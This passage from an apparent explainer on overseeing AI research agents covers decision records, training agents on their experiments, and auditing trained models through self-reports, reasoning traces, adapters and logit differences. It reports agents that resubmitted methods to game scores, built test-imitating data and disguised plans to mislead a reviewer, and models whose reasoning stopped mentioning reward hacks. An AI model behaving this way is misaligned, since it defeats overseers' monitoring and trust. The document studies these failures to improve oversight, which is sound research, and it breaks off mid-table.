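After each run, another monitor read the agents' complete transcripts, including their reasoning, and flagged suspected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged case in full and confirmed 39, or 2.4% of all methods. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a test. In eight, it disguised a plan that broke the rules to try to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. A few cases involved more than one of these. None of the cheating methods became a final result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection,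 so the monitor might miss a more careful agent's attempts.

### What a frozen paper proves

Freezing a paper proves that its text is older than the result, so the agent can't have seen a surprising score and then invented an argument that would have predicted it. Comparing the paper with the code gives good evidence that the agent ran the method it described. Both protections also apply to any decision record stored before the experiment starts.

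Neither protection shows that the stated motivation led the agent to choose the method. The agent ranks its candidates first and then writes a paper for the winner only, so it can still rationalise the choice, though not the result. The paper also doesn't mention the candidates that came second and third.

Chen and colleagues reproduce the paper that an agent wrote about the agents' best method against deception. Its motivation section explains why a model might state a fact correctly and then contradict it under pressure, and why a simple fix would make the model ignore legitimate instructions too. The section doesn't mention how any of the agents' earlier methods scored. But the agent could read a memory file of its own scores and a leaderboard of everyone's, and these very likely influenced its choice of method. To see those scores, an overseer would have to read the paper alongside the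 memory file and the leaderboard as they stood at the time.

The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer show another limit of comparing a paper with its code. The monitor looks for differences between the two, so it may miss a paper that describes the code accurately but misstates the purpose of a step, for instance by presenting imitation test questions as general practice material. Chen and colleagues found these attempts by reading the agents' reasoning.

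Chen and colleagues' setup would make it unusually easy to test whether an agent's stated reason is faithful. Because every session starts fresh, the agent's knowledge of earlier sessions comes from text files, which an overseer can copy and edit. The overseer could change one score in the memory file, start several sessions from the altered copy and several from the original, and see whether the agents rank their candidates differently. The study's own comparisons are coarser because they remove whole components. Without the forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap for sycophancy instead of 23.3%, and without the literature survey, the figure was 20.7% instead of 29.4%. Each condition was run only once.

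### Plans that must cite their evidence

A record can also point to the particular findings behind a choice. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents make decisions such as which examples a language model should train on. A coordinating agent proposes plans, each of which must cite the findings that motivated it and state a hypothesis, a mechanism, the expected observations, the conditions for rejecting the hypothesis and the controls. These commitments stay fixed once the system accepts a plan, so testing a different hypothesis requires a new plan.

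The system also has one agent analyse the results without seeing the plan, the hypothesis or any earlier findings. A second agent then compares this analysis with the plan's predictions. The system stores each finding with the conditions under which it held and a reference to the experiments it came from. A record of such conditions could have helped Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, which carried settings from a small data set over to a larger one, where several of them turned out to be harmful.

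Ding and colleagues trace one run in which three coordinators proposed 15 plans for selecting programming examples. The ninth plan, which was the most successful, took up an earlier plan's finding that redundant reasoning in the examples was a problem. It compared examples of similar length because an attempt to use shorter ones had failed, and it measured repetition with a fixed rule because an AI judge's ratings had proved uninformative in another plan. The trained model solved 48.1% of the test problems in at least one of three attempts, compared with 44.9% under the plan that the ninth built on.

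An overseer can check each part of such a plan against the finding it cites, as with the library entries that Cai and colleagues' agents cited. The evidence that the findings mattered is indirect. A version of the system without memory of earlier experiments produced worse strategies, which suggests that the memory helped overall but doesn't show that any particular cited finding did. The required fields also leave out the directions that the coordinator passed over, so they give an overseer reasons for the plan but no comparison with the alternatives.

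### The proposal for a decision record

In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December 2026), Trattner observes that journals ask researchers to disclose that they used AI, but not which choices it shaped. Since AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record of those choices as they work so that others can check them.

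UC OSPO Network's *Who Did the Thinking* reviews 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language models. The papers routinely name the model but almost never record which methods it suggested, or which suggestions the researchers accepted, rejected or revised. *Disclosure is not documentation* points out that a brief disclosure can satisfy a journal's policy without showing readers how the researchers used the tool.

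Trattner's proposal concerns people who use AI, but an overseer of a research agent needs the same information. Kalinin and colleagues propose a format for AI-controlled experiments that covers more than most logs do:

D_t = {G_t, E_t, R_t, 𝒜_t, U_t, a_t, τ_t, override, outcome}

For a decision at step t, the record contains the goal G, the evidence E, the objective or reward R, the candidate actions 𝒜, the uncertainty or estimated value U of those actions, the selected action a, the decision time τ, whether a person overrode the decision, and the outcome. In the record for run 41, 𝒜 contains the three options, a is the stricter filter, and U includes the expected gain of 0.5 points. A log can't supply the candidate actions. If the agent writes down only the action it selected, nobody can recover the others from the results.

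Kalinin and colleagues want human researchers to keep lighter records, because nobody can describe every small adjustment they make. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* likewise considers it neither practical nor necessary for researchers to log every interaction with a model. An agent can write records with little effort, so the constraint is the time an overseer has to read them. One reasonable compromise is for the agent to write full records only for choices that commit a substantial part of the budget or rule out a whole family of options. But the agent would then have to decide which choices are important enough to explain, and the interviews for Atlas suggest that agents don't always recognise them.

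### Records written to satisfy a reviewer

People who know that someone will judge a record tend to write it for the judge, as already happens with disclosure statements. University of Turku's *"We used AI for editing" is not enough* (2026) describes a sentence about language editing that appears in almost every biomedical journal, a formality that gives readers almost no information. The World Conferences on Research Integrity (WCRI, 2026), whose members are working towards a shared disclosure standard, warns that such a standard should not become a box-ticking exercise or an instrument of policing and punishment. Disclosure may also harm honest authors. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) cites studies in which disclosing the use of generative AI lowered trust in the work.

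Agents can face a similar incentive, even though they have no reputation to protect. In the August study, the evaluator scored only methods that had passed review, so an agent had to write an acceptable paper before it could make progress. Eight of the 1,601 methods involved an attempt to deceive the reviewer. That share is small, but the agents had only a few days, and nobody trained them on the reviewer's verdicts. If developers rewarded agents for records that reviewers approve of, the agents could learn to write persuasive reasons whether or not those reasons drove their choices.

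The objection is strongest against the parts of a record that nothing else can contradict. A paragraph of motivation is the clearest example, since an agent can always write a sensible one. Other parts are harder to fake. An overseer can trace "5 of 12" to the log, run a rejected option to see whether it deserved rejection, or remove a cited finding and have the agent choose again. At run 44, anyone can check whether the agent kept its promise to drop filtering after three gains below 0.1. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent failed a check of this kind when it repeatedly called for a new direction but didn't change course.

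An agent that has to rely on the same record people read has a practical reason to keep that record accurate. This works only if the agent has nowhere else to keep what it needs. In the August study, agents that disguised a plan worked out the real one in their reasoning and put an acceptable version in the submission. An overseer who reads only the submission would miss the real plan, so there is good reason to save the reasoning and memory files with every decision record and compare them in a random sample of cases.

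## How an agent's experiments are trained into its weights

Developers can train an agent's experience into the model's weights instead of storing it as text. Training makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. This applies to the model's choice of experiment too, because the model writes that choice as a string of tokens (words or word fragments), as it does all its output. Developers can reward outcomes, train the model to imitate successful runs, or train it to match a teacher model that is told how a run ended.

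### Rewarding outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm makes the tokens behind a good score more likely. In research, a single score often follows many decisions. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, trained a research agent of that name on past machine-learning competitions. They treated everything the agent wrote between two experiment results as one block and applied a single reward to every token in it:

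| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent's own error stopped the run | −1.0 |
| No such error, but nothing to score | −0.6 |
| Valid result below the medal threshold | −0.4 + T |
| Bronze or silver medal | 1.0 + T |
| Gold medal | 2.0 + T |

T is 0.2 if the score improved on the agent's previous valid result, −0.2 if it fell, and 0 otherwise. The model's input contains the task and its own history, including experiment results, but not the reward. The reward only determines how strongly and in which direction the algorithm changes the weights.

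This scheme would heavily penalize the nine crashes in the 40-run example. Suppose that no run earned a medal, that each gain counted as an improvement on the previous valid result, and that each valid failure counted as a fall. Data filtering would then average −0.43 per run and learning-rate schedules −0.69. Without the crashes, schedules would average −0.54, so the crashes more than double the gap between the two. Du and colleagues exclude infrastructure failures, but running out of memory because of an oversized batch would probably count as the agent's error. The algorithm would then discourage the decision to try a schedule as strongly as the choice of batch size that caused the crash.

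The developer can keep the code, logs and scores, along with the reward for each block. But some rewards don't come from experiments. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the agent's original model to predict most of the scores, and ran only about 10% of the groups of attempts. For the larger of their two agents, this cut training from 1,174 to 349 GPU-hours, and the agent did slightly better on new competitions.

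The executed experiments also helped to correct the predictions, but only by rescaling them, which can't reverse their order. If the predicting model learned from human text to wrongly expect filtering to beat schedules, that expectation can enter the agent's weights as if it were a result, so an overseer needs to know which rewards came from real runs.

### Imitating successful runs

In supervised training, the model is given a recorded run up to some point, and training makes the next recorded action more likely. Du and colleagues did this before the reinforcement learning, using 636 runs by two other models. For the competition tasks, they dropped runs whose best result stayed below a threshold. If a run's later submissions averaged more than 5% worse than its best one, they cut most of what came after the best submission. They used only the text that the agent wrote as training targets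 and kept the experiment outputs as context.

The choice of runs therefore shapes what the model learns. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes sampling up to 256 runs per task, with one filter that keeps only those that beat a baseline. In the 40-run example, such a filter would leave three schedule runs and five filtering runs. The crashes would no longer count against schedules, but the filter would also remove the 16 valid failures, so the model would train only on experiments that worked. Successful runs can also contain bad decisions. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that the model is trained to imitate every response in a run, including hallucinated reasoning and pointless exploration.

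Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryRSI*, selected their targets more narrowly. AI critics compared research hypotheses in pairs, and the system gave credit to the runs that had helped to produce the better ones. The credit for run i was

w_i = min(W_max, Σ_h b_ih)

where b_ih is the run's share of the credit for hypothesis h, and W_max is a cap. Of 15,792 runs, 2,397 remained, and training targeted only 2.12% of their 291 million tokens.

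This record links an assessment to the runs that earned credit and then to the exact text that the model learned to imitate. Most training leaves a much less detailed record. But a fixed rule gives coordinating agents 20% of the credit and splits the rest among the agents that did the work. These shares show which agents contributed to a hypothesis, but not how much each contribution changed the model.

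### Learning from a teacher with hindsight

Distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher assigns to each token. The teacher can be the same model with extra, or "privileged", information in its prompt. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines privileged information as any signal available in training but not in later use, such as hindsight about the model's own failures.

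In the method of Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the student attempts a task and receives feedback, for example an error message. The same model then rereads the attempt with the feedback in its prompt and calculates how likely each token would now be. For a possible token ŷ at position t, the training signal is

A_t(ŷ) = log [π_θ(ŷ | x, f, y_<t) / π_θ(ŷ | x, y_<t)]

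where x is the task, f the feedback and y_<t the attempt so far. The signal is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely. In one example, the model wrote code to list the numbers up to n and then read the feedback "Don't include n." The teacher's disagreement was concentrated where the code went wrong.

Feedback about a crash could therefore discourage the batch size that caused it, with little effect on the choice of schedule. A single reward per block can't separate the two. The feedback is also readable, so a developer can save it next to the attempt it changed. The approach is popular. *More Methods, Better Agents* (2026) counted 47 papers that appeared within 90 days in the summer of 2026 on distillation for training agents.

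### Testing judgment at decision forks

A decision fork is a point in a run where several directions are open and later results show which was better. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns forks from past runs into a test called Taste-Bench. The source runs were 2,677 attempts by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents at software engineering tasks, and 1,132 runs, published by METR, of older models on AI research tasks. Some forks come from two attempts at the same task that went in different directions, with one succeeding. Others come from a single run in which the agent tried one direction, failed and recovered with another.

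At one fork in its research, the agent had to repair a language model with a corrupted table of word representations. It could retrain the table with the rest of the model frozen, or keep looking for a better way to rescale it. Retraining lowered the model's error measure to 7.4, while rescaling reached only 10.1.

GPT-5.6 Sol searched the runs and proposed 4,657 candidate forks, but its own checks rejected most of them. Four other models then filtered the rest, discarding a question if all four could pick the better option from its wording alone and keeping it only if all four agreed with the answer after reading the full record. This left 502 questions, 390 on engineering and 112 on research. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had removed. When they had a clear preference after seeing the outcomes, it matched the answer in 170 of 172 judgments.

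The model taking the test sees the task, the record of the run up to the fork and two neutrally worded options. It answers each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and has to be right both times, so guessing scores 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. It had written the questions, which may have helped, though GPT-5.5 scored 59.5%. The filters remove easy questions, so these models would probably choose better at ordinary forks. The comparison does not include newer models, such as those in Nakayashiki's experiment.

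Scores depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared:

| When the better direction becomes clear | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact is visible before the fork | 158 | 62.3% |
| Hints before the fork are enough when combined | 219 | 42.9% |
| The first result after the fork settles it | 56 | 31.5% |
| It takes a completed check or more work | 69 | 21.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the answers when it sorted the questions into these groups, so the boundaries are somewhat uncertain. But the drop is large, and in the last group the models did no better than guessing. Late evidence decides 29% of the research questions, compared with 9% of the engineering questions.

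More reasoning did not help much. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 0.2 points and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rose by 2.2, both within the margin of error. Luna's score on the research questions rose from 43.8% to 54.5%, however, so extra reasoning may help some models there. Both models reasoned longest about the forks with the latest evidence, where they scored worst. Pan and colleagues suggest that the deciding evidence at these forks isn't available yet.

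Experience from similar experiments might fill part of this gap. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the results of AI experiments. Giving the models knowledge from earlier experiments could improve their rankings more than switching models or increasing reasoning effort did.

### Training on the forks

Pan and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the 390 engineering forks. They split the forks by task into two halves, trained a student on each half and tested it on the other. The training works as follows:

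1. A copy of the model serves as the teacher. Its prompt contains the question and a note that names the option that led to success and the one to avoid.
2. The teacher writes out its reasoning and chooses. It picked the option from the note in 638 of the 639 usable answers.
3. The student, which starts as the same model, sees the question without the note. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at up to 512 positions in the teacher's reasoning, and at the final answer.
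4. The student answers the training questions with its own reasoning, and a short second round of training adjusts only its final choice towards the correct option.

These steps change an adapter of 79.7 million added weights and leave the original weights unchanged. The distillation took about two hours on one GPU for each half.

Pan and colleagues describe the teacher as having seen the outcome, but its note gives only the answer, without the test results or any explanation of why one direction worked. The teacher therefore argues for a conclusion it already has, and the student learns to write similar arguments. The teacher's reasoning is thus weak evidence of why a direction succeeded, and an overseer has grounds to doubt the student's explanations too.

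On tasks it had not trained on, the student scored 47.9%, up from 30.0% before training. Part of the gain may come from answering in the required format more often, because an unreadable answer counts as wrong. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two options. The untrained model gave the better direction the higher probability in 53% of cases, and the student did so in 74%.

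The student also memorised many answers. It chose correctly on 92.9% of the questions it had trained on, compared with 62.4% of new ones. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) warns that the risk of memorisation grows as the teacher's extra information presupposes more of the solution, and Pan and colleagues' note reveals the solution.

Hindsight also cannot teach a student to predict something when nothing it sees offers a clue. *PAST* (2026) proves this for a toy task, writing a string of identical bits. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's random attempt and succeeds every time by repeating it. The student can't predict that bit from what it sees, so distillation teaches it nothing. Forks with late evidence may partly share this limit.

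Finally, Pan and colleagues had the students advise an executor, an agent running on the untrained Qwen3.6-27B, on 41 software tasks. At each fork found in earlier runs on these tasks, a student that had not trained on the task chose which option to take and which to avoid. The executor's prompt contained a note describing the situation and the two options. The students chose the better option at 77 of the 98 forks. The executor solved 14.6% of the tasks without advice, 33.7% with the students' advice and 39.0% when the advice was always correct.

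This shows that the trained judgment can be useful under favourable conditions. Earlier runs had revealed where agents tend to go wrong on these exact tasks, which wouldn't be known for a new project. The advice also came with an instruction to run tests before submitting, and no condition tested that instruction alone. Zhao and colleagues found that agents often do about as well when the lessons are replaced with meaningless text. None of the tasks was a research task.

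The notes let an overseer read what the student recommends at each fork. They don't give its reasons, which stay in the weights.

### The preference for filtering, without the lesson

Suppose a developer uses this method on the 40-run example. The choice is between a stricter filter and another schedule with smaller batches. The filter does better, and the student trains on that answer along with a few hundred others. The developer then deletes the logs.

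Once a preference is trained into the weights, an overseer has no written lesson to read or dispute, and has to discover the preference by giving the model choices or asking it questions. The weights also don't record which runs the preference came from. Methods for estimating which training examples caused a behaviour can narrow this down, but they have limits.

Correcting the mistake about the crashes is harder too. In a lesson library, the overseer edits one entry, but when the mistake is in the weights, the developer has to correct or remove the affected examples and train again from an earlier version of the model. Retraining Pan and colleagues' small adapter takes hours. If the developer has since trained the model on other things, that later training may need repeating as well. Deleting the adapter is quick, but it removes everything the student learned.

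A written lesson can also state where it applies, such as "on this task". The weights have no such label, so an agent that learned to avoid schedules on one task might also avoid them when it trains a large language model. Developers often want what an agent learns to carry over to other tasks. Du and colleagues trained their agent on competitions and scientific tasks, and it also got better at designing programs that help another model solve mathematics problems. The same training can produce both useful and harmful generalisation, and the developer doesn't choose between them directly.

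Over two rounds, the agents that Zhong and colleagues trained went from opening a new question in 21.7% of their steps to doing so in 5.0%, and AI graders' average score for novelty fell from 4.87 to 4.58. The credit rule may explain part of this, because it includes a bonus for improving or repairing an existing hypothesis, which a new question can't earn. The system could also revise the agents' workflow between rounds, so the change in weights may not be the only cause.

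*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained only on insecure code became broadly misaligned. One proposed reason is that a broad change to the model fits the training examples better than a narrow change of the same size. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward. These findings are a concern for agents that train on experiment scores, but they don't show that an ordinary preference for one method over another spreads as widely.

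### Whether saved data can replace the lesson

A developer who trains on experiments can still keep the runs, the filters that selected them, the rewards, the teacher's notes and reasoning, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different stages of training). An overseer could present the choice from run 41 to each checkpoint to see when the preference for filtering appeared.

In the 40-run example, the training data is in some ways better than the lesson. It includes the crashes, and an overseer could use the rewards to calculate the averages of −0.43 and −0.69 and predict that training would favour filtering. The developer could also correct the crash rewards, retrain from the same checkpoint and see whether the preference weakens. This is the same kind of test as editing a lesson, though it takes more compute. And the training data did help to produce the new weights, whereas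 an agent can ignore a lesson in its prompt.

But the archive is much harder to read. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about seven working years to read the 291 million tokens in Zhong and colleagues' training set. The 2% that served as direct targets would take around two months, and would often make little sense without the rest.

Even someone who read all the training data might not foresee what the model would learn from it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither human annotators nor frontier models can effectively spot the signals in training data that lead to unintended behaviour. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is an extreme example. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher model that prefers a certain animal and produces lists of numbers. A student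 that starts as the same model picks up the preference from those numbers, although people cannot see the pattern by inspecting the lists.

Pan and colleagues' teacher and student also start as the same model, so the teacher's reasoning could in principle pass on more than its words convey, though nobody has shown that this happened. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that subliminal learning appears to be brittle and finds that it can also transfer related traits.

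The training data are a fuller record of what went into the model than a lesson is, but a lesson, if the agent follows it, gives an overseer a prediction they can read in seconds. Overseers can measure how well the data support such predictions. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) sets up a test in which an auditor reads a training set and predicts what would surprise people about the resulting model, and a judge compares the prediction with what the model does. For a research agent, the auditor could read the 40 runs and their rewards, then predict what the trained model will choose at run 41 and on a task where schedules are known to work well.

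## What overseers can learn by questioning and inspecting a trained model

The overseer can still study the trained model if the developer in the 40-run example has deleted the runs or kept more training data than anyone can read. They can ask the model about its preferences, read the reasoning it writes before a choice, or compare its internals with those of the version before training. They can also give both versions the same choices and compare what they choose.

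### Asking the model about its preferences

The simplest approach is to ask the model a question such as "Do you favour learning-rate schedules or data filtering, and why?" The answer is informative only if training that changes a model's choices also changes what it reports about them. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) tested this by training models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risky gambles, without describing the behaviour, and then asking the models to describe themselves.

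*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reran three of these tests. One model learned to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to manoeuvre people into saying a particular word. The models described themselves correctly in every answer about gambles, 82–85% of answers about code and 56–72% of answers about the word game. But the ability was specific to each subject. When the researchers added the internal shift behind the self-description about gambles to a model answering the questions about code, only 18–22% of its answers matched the behaviour. A model that describes its attitude to risk correctly may therefore be wrong about how it picks experiments.

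A choice of experiment usually depends on several factors at once, and Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how heavily they weigh each one. They invented 100 fictional decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat. Each chose between two options by comparing their scores:

score(o) = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

Here o₁ to o₅ are attributes of option o, such as floor area or ceiling height, and each weight ω is a random number between −100 and 100. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were trained on 50 choices by each decision-maker but were not shown the weights. Their later choices followed the weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in new sessions, how heavily they weighed each attribute.

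The weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Versions without the training scored close to zero, so the reports did not come from general knowledge of what people like in a flat. Still, with a correlation of 0.5, a model would get even the direction of an attribute's influence right only about two thirds of the time if both sets of weights followed bell curves.

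Training improved the reports. When Plunkett and colleagues showed the models correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested the models on the other half, the correlations rose to about 0.75. The gain carried over to preferences the models had before the experiment, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. A developer could do the same with a research agent by instilling known preferences about invented research choices, training the agent to report them, and then asking about its real choices. Nobody has shown that this works outside choices between two options with a short list of attributes.

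*Tell Me About Yourself* and its successors ask models to describe their own tendencies. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested the narrower skill of predicting their own answers. After training, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, and they adjusted their predictions when their behaviour changed. Plunkett and colleagues object that a model could do this by working out its answer internally and reporting some feature of it, without any access to the reasons behind it. Such a prediction is also of little use to an overseer, who can ask the model the question and see how it answers.

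Models' self-reports look much less accurate when the change in their behavior is a side effect of training. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested 213 publicly available models that various developers had adapted from two open models. For 13 categories of harmful request, they measured whether each adapted model had become more or less willing to comply than the original, then asked it whether it had become safer, riskier or neither. The models were right 13% to 32% of the time, depending on the test, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some answers may not have fitted the study's labels, but the results show no sign of useful self-knowledge.

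The reliability of a self-report may thus depend on whether the preference was the main lesson of training or a by-product. An agent trained mostly on choices between schedules and filtering may well report that it prefers filtering. If training on image classifiers also made it avoid schedules for language models, overseers can't count on it to mention that.

Of the four conditions for legibility, self-reports clearly meet readability, and an overseer can get a report by asking a single question. But the reports are only partly faithful, and an overseer can't tell which are accurate without observing the model's choices. They also cover only what the overseer thought to ask.

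### Reading the reasoning before a choice

The reasoning that a model writes before a choice can influence that choice, unlike a later self-report, but it can also omit things that influenced the choice. An overseer can reveal such omissions by editing the prompt, as in the test for lessons. In the 40-run example, the overseer could give the agent one history that lists the nine crashes as failures and another that leaves them out. If the agent's choice differs between the two but its reasoning never mentions the crashes, the reasoning is an incomplete account of the choice.

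Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, wording related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

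A model that takes a shortcut and writes about it can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Omitting the mention preserves any score the shortcut earns, so training can unintentionally teach concealment. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

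Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen far less talk of shortcuts and might have concluded that the model was taking fewer. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, hacks that the reasoning left out roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The reasoning still mentioned most hacks at the end, so it remained useful for catching them, but the absence of any mention had become much weaker evidence of good behaviour. Even at the start, the reasoning left out about one hack in nine.

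A developer of research agents could easily make the same mistake. Some agents in Anthropic's August study wrote, in effect, "I'll submit the same method again and hope for a better score". If a developer penalised reasoning that contains such plans, an agent might stop resubmitting, or it might keep resubmitting and write that it needs a "stability check".

Penalising only the final answer may not avoid the problem. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes models in toy environments that were penalised for mentioning in their output that they had cheated in a particular way. Their reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too, although nothing penalised the reasoning directly. A decision record is also an output, so penalising records that disclose weak reasons may make models less candid in their private reasoning as well.

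OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* is more hopeful, because a model that has trouble shaping its reasoning on purpose will also have trouble hiding things from a monitor that reads it. However, Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for such control did not exist yet. Gemini models generally score higher than OpenAI's. A test of deliberate control also doesn't measure what a training penalty can do, since the Gemini run changed what the model wrote without anyone telling it to hide anything.

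An overseer can read an agent's written reasoning and check one piece of it quickly, but if the agent makes hundreds of choices a day, the overseer will need another model to do most of the reading. How faithful and complete the reasoning is depends on how the agent was trained. According to Dragan and Popa, Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and the accidental run is an example of why. Before relying on reasoning, an overseer should therefore find out whether any reward or penalty has ever depended on it, or on text that the model writes from it.

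### Putting the change inside the model into words

The difference between the weights before and after training contains everything the model learned from the 40 runs, but it is a list of millions of numbers, even for an adapter as small as Pan and colleagues'. Researchers have developed two ways to describe such a difference in words. One trains the model to describe its own change, and the other compares the old and new versions' predictions on ordinary text.

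Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, did the first as follows:

1. They made 4,760 variants of a model. Each had learned to bring up one particular topic, but only when a secret code appeared in the user's message.
2. They trained a single adapter on 4,660 of the variants. With the adapter attached, each variant had to answer "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.
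3. They attached the same adapter to the 100 variants it had not trained on and asked the question again.

A model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on how close they were to the true topic. The variants' answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. When another model guessed the topic from the variants' replies to 20 ordinary questions, its guesses scored 1.38. The adapter also did well on types of trigger it had not been trained on. But it was essentially useless on a second task, summarising the news story that a model had been trained on, so Goel and colleagues had to train another adapter for that task.

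In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and a more varied set of implanted behaviours, and added a second round of training that favoured accurate reports over invented ones. They then tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each hide one of 14 worrying behaviours and have been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator that could use the adapter named the hidden behaviour in one of its ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next best tool and 44% using the best tool that reads a model's internals.

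Another test is closer to the overseer's problem. The model had learned 52 separate habits that all served the goal of pleasing the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Over 100 questions, the adapter brought out 16 of the habits but never the goal. Shenoy and colleagues brought out two habits when they questioned the model without the adapter. For a research agent, this would be like an overseer learning that the agent avoids schedules, large batches and long runs, but not that it avoids anything likely to crash.

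The adapter also tends to report behaviours it was trained on in models that have none of them. It described models as deliberately underperforming in 33% of responses when this was true, and in 16% of responses when the models had other hidden faults. An overseer therefore can't take a report such as "I avoid learning-rate schedules" at face value.

Shenoy and colleagues implanted two behaviours in some models before they built the adapter and in others afterwards. The adapter reported behaviours added afterwards in 22–26% of responses, but those already in the starting model in only 8–10%. Adapters of this type are therefore better at finding what recent training added than leanings the model already had, which limits what they can reveal about judgment that an agent learned from human text.

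Yoshida and colleagues applied adapters to their 213 public models, where nobody had implanted the changes on purpose. Their improved adapter processes the original model's signals and the changes from training separately. For models that were new to the adapter, it correctly identified whether they had become safer, riskier or neither in 73% of cases for one family of models and 61% for the other. A baseline of always giving the most common answer would have scored 65% and 54%. When the category of harm was new as well, the adapter scored 56% and 52%, compared with 48% and 51% for the baseline. The adapter did much better than asking the models directly, but only slightly better than the baseline.

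Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare predictions instead, which requires no special training. At each position in a piece of ordinary web text, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Kocher and colleagues subtract the old model's score from the new one's:

Δ(v, x) = ℓ_new(v, x) − ℓ_old(v, x)

Overseers can look for what a model has learned by noting which tokens' scores rose most after training at each position in a text, then counting how often each token appears among them across many texts. A model trained on documents about baking, for example, gives "cake" a higher score even in texts about something else. In models with injected biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases. This is a useful start on a hard search, since Kocher and colleagues note that some human teams failed to uncover a model's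 hidden biases after tens of hours of work.

For the agent in the 40-run example, the list might contain "filter", "labels" and "noisy". This would suggest that training had been about cleaning data, but it wouldn't show whether the agent now prefers cleaning or has just read a lot about it. Because the list contains only the tokens that rose, a learned aversion to schedules would be visible only through the tokens that replaced them. The list also picks up accidental features of the data. In one model trained on false facts about baking and programming, Kocher and colleagues found a cluster of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

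*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a similar trace in activations, the intermediate signals inside the network. The difference between the model's activations before and after finetuning, measured on the first few tokens of random text, often reveals what the training was for. Kocher and colleagues report that this method gets worse when developers mix unrelated data into the training, and that their own method holds up better. Real training data is usually mixed. A preference for filtering that came from one choice among several hundred would also leave a much fainter trace than a whole data set about cakes.

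Adapters report in readable sentences, while token lists take some guesswork to interpret. Both depend on the change in the weights, so they are tied more closely to what the model learned than a human-sounding explanation is. But adapters sometimes invent reports, so they are only partly faithful. Neither method is close to complete. An adapter can examine a new model with little effort, but only after someone has built hundreds of models with known behaviours. Kocher and colleagues' method needs only the scores of both versions of the model, so the developer must have kept the old one.

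### Giving the model the same choices before and after training

To find out whether training changed a preference, an overseer can also measure the preference twice. The overseer writes a fixed set of decision forks, puts them to the model before a round of training and again after it, and compares the answers. For fork k, the change is

change(k) = share choosing B after training − share choosing B before

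where A is a learning-rate schedule and B is data filtering. The forks should include the original situation, some where the preference ought to make no difference, and some where B is the wrong choice. The invented results below are for a model that trained on the 40 runs, with 200 answers per fork from each version and the order of the options reversed in half of them.

| Fork | Chose B before | Chose B after | Change in points |
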